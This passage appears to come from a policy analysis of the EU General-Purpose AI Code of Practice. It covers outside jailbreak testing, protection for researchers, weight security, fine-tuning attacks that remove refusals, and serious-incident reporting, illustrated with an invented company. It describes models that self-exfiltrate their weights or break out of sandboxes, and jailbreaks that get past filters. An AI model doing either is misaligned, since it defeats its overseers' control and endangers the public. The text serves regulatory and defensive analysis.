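The comparison is weaker on jailbreaks because capability benchmarks don't show whether a new model is easier to jailbreak than the old one, and its last part covers only *known* differences. A company that changed its refusal training and ran no attacks afterwards might not know of any difference. Models from before July 2025 can also serve as references without having been assessed under the Code, unless there are grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

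Small increases could also add up. If each new model scored 2% higher than the one before and served as the reference for the next, the tenth would score about 22% higher than the original (1.02¹⁰ = 1.22). The Code doesn't explicitly forbid such a chain, but it arguably prevents one, because a model that skipped outside testing hasn't completed the full assessment and so can't become a reference.

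A reference model can lose its status, for instance if a newly published jailbreak shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference for the newer model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. That is a long time given that a jailbreak can spread in days, but the signatory must act sooner if the newer model's own risks become unacceptable.

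### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and its chains of thought as available.

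A researcher can use the helpful-only version to check how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. If the public version gives the same answer after a jailbreak as the helpful-only version gives to a plain question, getting past the safeguards has not made the answer any less useful. Chains of thought can help show why an attack worked, for example that the model treated a dangerous request as a chemistry exercise.

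Signatories can provide access over the internet, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, which may be stricter for more sensitive versions, such as the helpful-only one. They don't have to provide this access for a risk if the model is as safe as a reference model, or safer, with respect to that risk. A company that uses this exception therefore avoids outside testing for that risk both before and after release.

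The privacy rule is looser after a model's release than before it. Signatories may view and store these evaluators' results, but only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they may not train models on the test material without permission. A company can therefore fix a jailbreak while the researcher is still investigating it.

### The promise not to retaliate

Trying to jailbreak a model can look exactly like trying to misuse it. Larkspur, the invented company from the section on release decisions, suspends any account after five suspicious requests, so it would quickly suspend a jailbreak researcher. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. The Code doesn't define the phrase, but it presumably covers lawsuits and account bans. Larkspur would have to exempt approved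 researchers from its automatic suspensions.

The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission.
2. They don't intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
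3. They don't deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public.
4. They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The third condition is new in the final text, and it could cause problems for anyone testing biological safeguards. A researcher who gets a model to write real instructions for a pathogen proves that the jailbreak works but also produces dangerous material. Agreeing on harmless stand-in questions beforehand would be prudent.

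Under the fifth condition, the company's procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. If an approved researcher reports a jailbreak to Larkspur, she can normally publish about six weeks later, whether or not Larkspur has fixed the problem. If Larkspur responds by closing her account or suing her, it breaks its commitment under the Code.

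Larkspur may insist on a longer delay if it is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. That could easily apply to a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, so researchers have the least certainty about when they can publish their most serious findings. The Code does not cap the extension or require anyone outside the company to approve it. A delay may well be right while the company works on a fix, but a company could also use it to avoid embarrassment.

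Many people who find jailbreaks probably don't have this protection. The passage on retaliation follows the rules for selecting evaluators, so it most naturally reads as covering only those the company has accepted. A student who finds a jailbreak on an ordinary account, a journalist who tests a chatbot for an article and a researcher whose application failed would have to rely on the company's goodwill or on other law. They could argue that the glossary defines evaluators by their independence rather than their selection, but relying on that argument would be risky.

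It is also unclear whether evaluators hired before release are protected, because the promise of legal protection appears in the measure on monitoring after release. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had guaranteed them non-retaliation and the ability to report results independently. Under the final text, signatories are only asked to let these evaluators control the publication of their findings, within existing confidentiality obligations, so evaluators need to negotiate protection in their contracts. For a company's own staff, who aren't independent evaluators, the Code mentions non-retaliation only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

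A signatory's promise not to take legal action against researchers binds only that signatory, so a prosecutor or another company whose product contains the model could still act. If the signatory breaks the promise, the researcher's practical remedy may be a complaint to the AI Office, because she isn't a party to the Code.

### From risk assessment to model evaluation

The duty to use outsiders became firmer from draft to draft, but the final text gave them a narrower task.

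| Version | Before release | Exceptions | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts, who may also review evidence and safeguards | None listed, but the general commitment applies "as appropriate" | Companies enable independent testing, for example with access and assurances of non-retaliation |
| Second draft | Outside assessors carry out parts of the risk assessment, but only for risks where the model may be more dangerous than those on the market or the company lacks expertise | No qualified assessor found after a good-faith effort | Safe harbour for researchers; an indicator allows publication after 60 days |
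| Third draft | Outside risk assessments, including model evaluations, for all identified risks from 2 November 2025 | Model safely derived from another, or similarly safe or safer; no qualified assessor found | Research programme with free credits; publication after at most 30 days |
| Final text | Outside model evaluations for each systemic risk | Model similarly safe or safer; no qualified evaluator found | Free access to three kinds of material; publication normally after at most 30 business days |

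Under the second draft, a company with a strong internal team could avoid outside assessment of a risk by showing that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. The third draft instead required outside assessment of every identified risk unless an exception applied. The final text keeps that structure but removes the grace period that would have run to November 2025.

Model evaluation is only the part of risk assessment that tests the model. The full process runs from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. Suppose an outside team finds that it can break a biological filter in seven hours. As model evaluators, its members report that result, and the company decides whether seven hours is enough to deter an attacker. If they were also risk assessors, they could challenge the company's claim that it is.

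The second draft also encouraged companies to have outsiders review their Frameworks and Model Reports as a whole, and required them to record any disagreement with an assessor's conclusions. Signatories now only have to describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision. The change removes outside scrutiny of companies' own criteria for acceptable risk, the part of the process where the Code gives them the most freedom.

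### The dispute over compulsory testing

By the second draft, the chairs had received conflicting views on outside assessment. Providers said that there were too few evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that outside assessment could turn into prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. The chairs responded to the concern about prior approval by saying that a company could disagree with its assessors and that the AI Office would receive the results only at release. The final text works the same way, so an evaluator can't block a model's release.

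*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for outside assessment to become voluntary. It argued that recital 114 of the AI Act lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate, that few experts could assess systemic risks at model level, and that nobody yet had sound criteria for judging whether an outside test was valid. It concluded that compulsory assessment would use up limited resources for no clear benefit.

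The paper proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if the model posed additional risks, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. A developer with that expertise in-house would therefore not have been encouraged to bring in outsiders, however dangerous its model.

The legal argument against requiring outside evaluators has some force. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without mentioning outsiders, and the recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives. But the recital's phrase "as appropriate" does not necessarily leave the choice to the provider. The chairs took the recital to mean that some cases call for outside assessment, and they presented the second draft's conditions as an interpretation of it. A company that disagrees can also decline to sign the Code.

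The Ada Lovelace Institute called independent external assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny" and welcomed the third draft for making it harder for providers to exclude themselves. It also disputed that the rules would be a heavy burden, putting the cost of testing, monitoring and transparency at a small fraction of what the affected companies spend on computing power for training. The drafters expected the rules on systemic risk to apply to only 5 to 15 companies at any time.

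By contrast, Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (2025) that the draft had "severely restricted" external audits, which favored dominant companies that can more easily audit themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's reading fits the text better on testing before release, because the third draft extended outside assessment to every identified risk. Küsters has a stronger case on competition. If outside testing were optional, a large developer could point to its own red team, while a small one would have more trouble convincing customers that its safeguards worked.

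The Code makes an exception for companies that can't find an outside evaluator, and a shortage of evaluators justifies no broader exemption. The industry's doubts about the quality of outside tests are more serious, since a weak evaluator may miss a jailbreak and give false reassurance. But a company's internal tests raise the same doubts, and fewer people can check them.

### Who can do the testing

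Some capable evaluators clearly exist, such as AISI and FAR.AI. The European Commission has also begun to pay for expertise of its own.

In May 2025 the European Commission opened a €9 million tender for technical help in assessing systemic risks, as MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported. The tender had six lots, five of them for particular risks. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists budgets of €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, €2 million for cyber offence and €1.8 million for loss of control.

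FAR.AI leads the consortium that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. SecureBio is developing the biological tests and lists SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the other members (SecureBio, 2026). A further contract covers sociotechnical risks (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026).

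In November 2026, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the IT services company Capgemini would lead another group. The programme could result in mandatory technical audits before highly capable models are deployed in the EU. This would go well beyond Appendix 3.5, under which the signatory picks the evaluator.

These contractors work for the regulator. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice refers to the AI Office's powers to monitor compliance and evaluate models itself, and to the Commission's power to request safeguards or restrict a model's availability. The Office's tests don't automatically count as a signatory's own outside evaluation. A signatory may want to hire the same specialists, though. SecureBio, for example, works for both the EU and the US government, and OpenAI and Anthropic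 use one of its tests. Because there are so few specialists, an organisation could test a model for its developer and then assess the same developer for the AI Office. The Code's definition of independence doesn't address that conflict.

The AI Office has been working on questions the Code left open. It held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators must be, and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert input on "embedded" evaluations, which presumably means evaluators work inside the company.

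More evaluators won't help much if nobody can compare their results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers' biological evaluations differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that these evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version and covered trusted access programmes less consistently, though such programmes can materially change a model's biological risk. If vetted customers get a version with weaker filters, a test of the public version is weak evidence of what a dishonest customer could do.

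Access can also come late, even for public authorities. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) describes one case. Measure 3.5 sets no deadline for admitting evaluators after release, whereas an indicator in the second draft gave companies 30 days from a formal request.

It is hard to tell how much outside testing signatories have commissioned. They explain their use of evaluators, or their reasons for having none, in Model Reports that go to the AI Office, but the summaries they publish don't have to include this information. The Office could publish how many models had outside testing for each risk, and how many relied on an exception, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

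## Model weights: theft, open release and removal of safeguards

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can repair a broken filter, suspend an account or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a stolen or published copy of the weights.

### What the weights give an attacker

Someone who has the weights can run the model without its filters, on their own or rented computers. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to suspend.

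A fine-tuning attack can then remove the refusals. This is easy because, according to earlier research quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Developers usually teach refusals by fine-tuning, so the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. Attackers could consistently undo even safeguards designed to resist tampering within several hundred training steps, each a small update to the weights.

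The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights from theft. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that the computing power costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. It also reported that at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had already leaked and could not be taken back.

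A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers takes a smaller risk, because it can inspect the training examples, test the altered model and keep its filters running. An attacker may still train away the model's refusals, but must also get past the other safeguards.

### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so that the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access or release stay acceptable. The signatory first defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop.

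The signatory writes this goal itself, as it does its risk tiers, but the Code sets a minimum. The goal must cover outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals (Samwald et al.). The attackers spend several months and up to €1 million, and already have major infrastructure for cyber-attacks but no access to the company.

That budget is less than 2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so a criminal group could find the theft worth the money. The goal must also cover insiders and "other expected threat actors", and take into account how capable the signatory's models are and will become. The Code doesn't mention foreign governments here, but a company that expects one to attack must include it in the goal.

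### The protections in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists the defences. A gang of ten might want to steal the weights from Larkspur, the invented company whose model reached a dangerous biological tier.

The gang starts by emailing Larkspur's staff links to a fake login page. Appendix 4.1 requires filters against such emails and a second proof of identity at login, so a stolen password isn't enough. It also requires prompt software updates and a "zero trust" network, which doesn't give a device access merely because it is inside the company.

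If the gang gets in anyway, it will look for a copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine. Under Appendix 4.2, Larkspur keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and an alert goes off if anyone copies them to a device Larkspur doesn't manage. Larkspur also encrypts the stored weights, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip and decrypts the weights only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, it uses hardware that protects the weights while the model is running.

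Some software must still have access to the weights for the model to answer anyone. Appendix 4.3 requires Larkspur to authorise each such program and person individually and to check the list at least every six months. Larkspur must also make the weights harder to copy, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. RAND puts the weights of the largest models in the terabytes. Copying one terabyte would take under three hours at 100 megabytes per second but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second, which gives Larkspur's security team more time to notice.

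Appendix 4.5 requires Larkspur to test these defences with simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and software that detects intruders. But it calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. This rule is weaker than the one for model evaluations, where outside evaluators are the default.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change in its Model Report. It may also strengthen its security in stages as a model becomes more capable.

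### The model as an insider

The Code's definition of insider threats includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies and accidental leaks. It also includes AI models, particularly "model self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had already named models as an insider threat, to account for models that go rogue while their developer uses them internally.

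A copy that escaped in this way would run without the company's monitoring, and the company might be unable to shut it down. The main measure against this in Appendix 4.4 is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the model's code can reach. Signatories must also check training data for signs of tampering, because an insider could sabotage a model through its data. The appendix's other measures against insiders, background checks and staff training, can't stop a model from escaping.

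A model that works for the company is hard to keep in a sandbox. If it writes code, it needs access to code and servers, and each permission opens another possible way out of the sandbox. Limits on copying speed are useful because they restrict both humans and models.

The Code describes outside attackers by their people, months and money, but gives no comparable measure of a model's skill. A signatory would have to infer from its own cyber tests how strong the sandbox needs to be. In AISI's recent tests, two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network that had no planned way in, which suggests that the sandbox would have to be very strong.

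### From RAND's SL3 to a self-defined goal

Under the third draft, signatories had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". RAND's scheme matches five security levels to five classes of attacker. RAND researchers reprinted the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later report on protecting the methods behind AI models.

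| Level | Attackers the system should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in their standard operations | 100, from varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
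| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An SL3 system is one that can "likely thwart" the attackers in its row. At a minimum, RAND would expect the company to keep the weights on dedicated devices and let staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND would also expect it to require more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, monitor its entire supply chain, have two independent layers of security, and pay an elite outside team to attack them. RAND offered the list as guidance, not as a compliance standard.

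The minimum attacker is practically the same in the final Code, which repeats RAND's description of the SL3 attacker almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. Like SL3, the Code includes insiders, but it also explicitly counts models as insiders.

The final text is more prescriptive about methods than the third draft. The chairs had adopted SL3 because participants found the second draft's security measures too prescriptive, and the third draft offered measures only as "illustrative examples". The final text turned most of them into measures that a signatory must adopt or replace with an equivalent.

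In other respects it is weaker:

- **Likelihood of success.** SL3 describes a system that would probably stop the attack. The Security Goal only names the attackers that the defences are "intended to protect against", though the remaining risk must still be acceptable.
- **States.** The third draft required SL4 if a signatory could reasonably foresee attackers of that class. The final text has no second level. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the top cyber-capable nations can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year, so a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect one. But it can now choose its own defence against them.
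- **Know-how.** The third draft also protected training code, training data and "algorithmic insights", the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Appendix 4 concentrates on the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with those techniques could train a model that never had any safeguards, though it would cost far more than running a stolen one.
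- **Defence in depth.** Appendix 4 mentions neither supply chains nor two independent layers of security. The third draft's examples didn't either, but a company aiming for SL3 would have found both in RAND's list.

So the final text is somewhat weaker, mainly against theft by states. How much this matters in practice depends on the AI Office. Signatories must describe in their Model Reports how far their security aligns with international standards or other guidance, and the Code gives RAND's report as an example. The Office could therefore ask every signatory which RAND level it meets and why it chose that level.

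### When the security duties end

Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once its weights are publicly available for download. RAND likewise argues that securing particular copies has no value after that point, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

A closed model is also exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is freely available. The third draft's security commitment did not contain this exemption.

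But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities count. An open-weight model whose developer removed material about pathogens from the training data might be better than a closed model at almost everything but worse at virology. The closed model would then still be worth stealing. The exemption should therefore apply only if the open model is at least as capable in each dangerous area, and the AI Office could say so in guidance.

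The exemption may also end a closed model's protection under the Code within a year of release. O'Brien and colleagues found that open-weight models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months, and *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for open-weight models, puts the lag at only several months.

### What "release strategy" means for open weights

Signatories must still have adequate safeguards after publishing a model's weights. Measure 5.1 applies throughout the model's lifecycle, and it requires signatories to make their safeguards robust under attack and to take their release strategy into account.

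A developer might read that as leniency, since the third draft acknowledged that commitments "may need to be adapted" to the different tools available when weights are freely released. On this reading, an open-weight developer is expected to do what it can, but not to run a filter on other people's computers.

The final text better supports a stricter reading. Safeguards must keep systemic risks acceptable, and nothing in Commitment 4 makes a risk more acceptable because the developer has fewer ways to reduce it. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to unacceptable risk, but once the weights are published, a developer can't recall the copies others have downloaded. The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to cover years of attacks and improvements by other people.

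Larkspur's release depended on refusals, a filter and account checks. If Larkspur published the weights, attackers could train away the refusals and run the model without the filter or account checks. The model would then help beginners as much as the helpful-only version did in Larkspur's trial, a level of risk that its own Framework classifies as unacceptable.

An open-weight model can thus meet Measure 5.1 either by being too weak to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards, or by having safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

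### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

The most promising results on the second route come from removing dangerous knowledge before the model learns it. O'Brien and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For some of the models, they first filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data.

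Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

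The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on texts about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Earlier methods, which alter a model after its main training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge safely by using multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology.

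The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, but it is unclear how much they lost in legitimate biology, since the researchers deliberately filtered too much rather than too little. A vaccine developer might find such a model less useful. The publisher of an open model, unlike the developer of a closed one, can't give vetted laboratories a fuller version without also giving them its weights.

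The defence also has a serious gap, because a model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it in the prompt or connects the model to a search tool. The researchers found that circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

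This gap probably matters more for highly capable models, because they could read fifty technical papers and work out a procedure, while a small model may understand little of even one.

Even 10,000 steps is a modest obstacle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that an attack on a model that resists thousands of steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attack on the filtered models used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of their training data. An attacker with a budget of €1 million, like those in the Security Goal, could run a much longer attack.

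Developers also cannot easily show how well their safeguards hold. *TamperBench* describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because researchers use different attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences. The tests also cover harmless fine-tuning, which can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

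Most developers of leading open-weight models don't report hostile fine-tuning tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies only one exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the company reported tests from before the release. Appendix 3.3 explicitly requires a signatory's tests to cover fine-tuning attacks. A signatory would break its commitment if it relied on refusals, published the weights of a model with systemic risk and skipped these tests.

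On this evidence, a highly capable open-weight model can't meet Measure 5.1 if its developer relies on safeguards to make the risk acceptable. A less capable model might meet it, particularly if filtering has kept its biological capabilities below a dangerous tier. The developer then has to show that the model lacks those dangerous capabilities and that an attacker with documents, tools and a fine-tuning budget can't restore them.

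A developer could also argue that its release adds little danger because an equally capable open-weight model already exists. But every developer could make this argument, and any small increase in capability from an open-weight release would be permanent.

### Open developers' concerns and the case for staging

Hugging Face, which disputed three of the four compulsory risks, also objected to how the third draft would affect open development. It doubted that the rules would cover as few companies as the drafters estimated. It argued that small teams increasingly match the best models by building on open components, so the rules could reach developers who can't afford elaborate risk assessments. It feared that the technology would end up in fewer hands. It also noted that the draft mostly used "proportionate" to mean proportionate to the risk, not to the developer's size.

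The final text lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluation. It rightly gives them no lighter version of Measure 5.1, because a developer's small size does not make a dangerous model safer.

Hugging Face's best argument is that the more transparent open systems allow robust, verifiable studies of the risks that the Code addresses. The work on fine-tuning attacks supports this. *TamperBench* needed models that its researchers could alter freely, and O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could continue the work. Much of this research can use models far below any dangerous tier, although results from small models may not hold for large ones. For the most capable models, Measure 3.5 gives selected outside evaluators access without the weights being published, but far fewer people can then take part.

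Staged access is a compromise between permanent secrecy and immediate publication. The Code's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". Publication can't be undone, but a developer that waits can still publish later. In the meantime, it can watch how people misuse the model, test the model with fine-tuning attacks, and give hospitals or software maintainers time to repair any weaknesses found.

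However, little misuse during a year of API access doesn't prove that the weights are safe to publish. Filters and account suspensions may have kept misuse low, and publication removes both. A developer that relied on them has to reassess the risk before it publishes the weights, starting from what the model can do once someone has trained away its refusals.

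## Monitoring and reporting when a safeguard fails

A safeguard that held in every test may still fail months after release. Two commitments mainly determine what the AI Office then learns and how soon. Signatories commit to writing a Model Report before release and keeping it up to date (Commitment 7), and to reporting serious incidents (Commitment 9).

### What the AI Office learns before release

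Larkspur, the invented company whose model reached a dangerous biological tier, relies on refusal training, a filter and account checks. Under Measure 7.3, its Model Report must describe all three, explain how they meet Measure 5.1 and state their limitations. Larkspur might write that its filter stopped 95% of the jailbreaks in its tests, and that a single jailbreak could get past both the filter and the refusal training.

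The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, so the AI Office can see how much the safeguards reduce it. At Larkspur, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard would raise the risk to that of the fully elicited model.

Measure 7.1 requires the signatory to list the topics on which the model should refuse and to supply the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message. The Office can use these to distinguish a failed safeguard from a design choice. For example, if the model explains how a toxin affects the body and the signatory never meant it to refuse such questions, the answer is not the result of a jailbreak.

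The signatory must also describe any new safeguards it plans for the versions it will develop over the next six months. Under Measure 7.5, it reports developments that could change how well safeguards work, for example if the model's written reasoning becomes harder to follow. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

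A signatory may redact the report it gives the Office only where national security laws require it. If the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding but need not include the detailed account of its safeguards. Larkspur's model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the Office could read how the filter works.

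### What the public sees

The public gets much less information, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Model Report summary describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

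Larkspur has good reason not to publish the words that trigger its filter, since attackers would avoid them. It could also leave out the 95% figure, which would be of little use to attackers but help customers compare Larkspur with its rivals. Readers of the summary couldn't tell whether Larkspur had omitted the figure for security or to avoid embarrassment.

Commitment 9 contains no duty to publish incident reports. They go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

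### How a signatory finds out

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it from the market. The Code lists eleven methods, which signatories must take into account, though they don't have to use all of them. Some rely on other people to report problems, for example through feedback forms, anonymous channels or bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. A signatory can also search public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse. On its own servers, it can analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, record breaches of its terms of use and read reasoning that the model doesn't show to users.

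Logs can reveal a jailbreak that nobody has reported, but only if the signatory can see the traffic. After publishing a model's weights, the signatory depends much more on forums and reports from others, but searching forums won't reveal an attacker who keeps a jailbreak private.

Signatories must review sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers to track serious incidents. They must tell users and the companies that build on their models about any direct channels for reporting incidents. A signatory that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model there.

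### A universal jailbreak at Larkspur

On 1 February, a Larkspur employee finds a forum post with a prompt that gets past both the refusals and the filter for almost any question about biology. As far as Larkspur knows, nobody has used it to cause harm.

Larkspur's Model Report listed this event as one that would invalidate its case for release, so Measure 7.6 requires Larkspur to update the report, based on a new full risk assessment. In the meantime, Larkspur must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. A trick that worked once, on a question whose answer is in any textbook, would not require an update, because it wouldn't "materially" undermine Larkspur's justification.

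Larkspur should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It must then give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of it being "confirmed", which means Larkspur's own managers have approved it. If the assessment takes six weeks and approval takes another two, the Office could receive the update nine weeks after the forum post without Larkspur missing any fixed deadline.

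Larkspur may also have to reassess its Framework, which covers all its models. Measure 1.3 requires an assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it. Such grounds include a safeguard becoming materially less effective. A new Model Report might be enough if the jailbreak exploited a wrong setting in one filter, but the Framework itself needs to change if the jailbreak defeats the kind of filter it prescribes for every model at this tier. The AI Office receives the Framework and its updates, but Larkspur wouldn't have to send an assessment that led to no changes.

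Suppose a user uses the jailbreak to get instructions for growing a pathogen and tries to order the materials, but the supplier refuses. This is a near miss, which the Code's glossary defines as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". It is another reason to update the Model Report, but it doesn't require an incident report. The Office might hear of it later through a report on a serious incident, which must include any related patterns the signatory has detected, such as data on near misses.

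It is less clear whether the forum post alone was a near miss, because the glossary does not specify how close the harm must have come to happening. A broad reading would cover every working jailbreak for a dangerous subject, since somebody could have used it, while a narrow reading would require an actual attempt to cause harm.

### When harm starts the clock

On 1 March, Larkspur learns that another user made a toxin with the model's help and that a neighbour has died. This is a serious incident under the AI Act. The definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, that directly or indirectly led to one of the listed harms, which include death.

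The Code sets deadlines for the initial report according to the type of harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyber-attacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

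The reporting period starts on the day the signatory learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm occurred. The signatory must report even without proof if it considers it reasonably likely that the model caused the harm. It may miss the deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

Larkspur therefore has until 11 March to submit its initial report. The report must give the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that the model was involved. It must also state what Larkspur has done in response and what Larkspur recommends the authorities do. If Larkspur doesn't know some of this yet, it records that in the report.

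The root-cause analysis explains why the safeguards failed, and it can come after the initial report. It must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", so Larkspur would have to include the jailbreak and explain how it got past both the refusals and the filter. Larkspur adds this information, as it becomes available, in interim reports at least every four weeks. If it filed the initial report on 11 March, the first interim report would be due by 8 April.

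The signatory must submit the final report, with the complete analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If Larkspur resolves the incident on 20 April, it has until 19 June, 110 days after it learned of the death. There is no limit on how long an incident may remain unresolved, but the interim reports continue until it is resolved.

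If the jailbreak leads to similar incidents within the reporting period, Larkspur may include them in its reports on the first incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Code's recitals state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm network act legal compares this to data breach notification under the GDPR and says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Larkspur's lawyers might well worry about a root-cause analysis showing that the company had known of the weakness for a month.

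According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had made incident reporting for general-purpose AI mandatory by July 2025. The European Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, with fields based on Commitment 9 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The template helps companies report an incident but is less help in deciding whether it is serious enough to report. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) covers high-risk AI systems and leaves out the Article 55 reporting duty.

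### The models that escaped their tests

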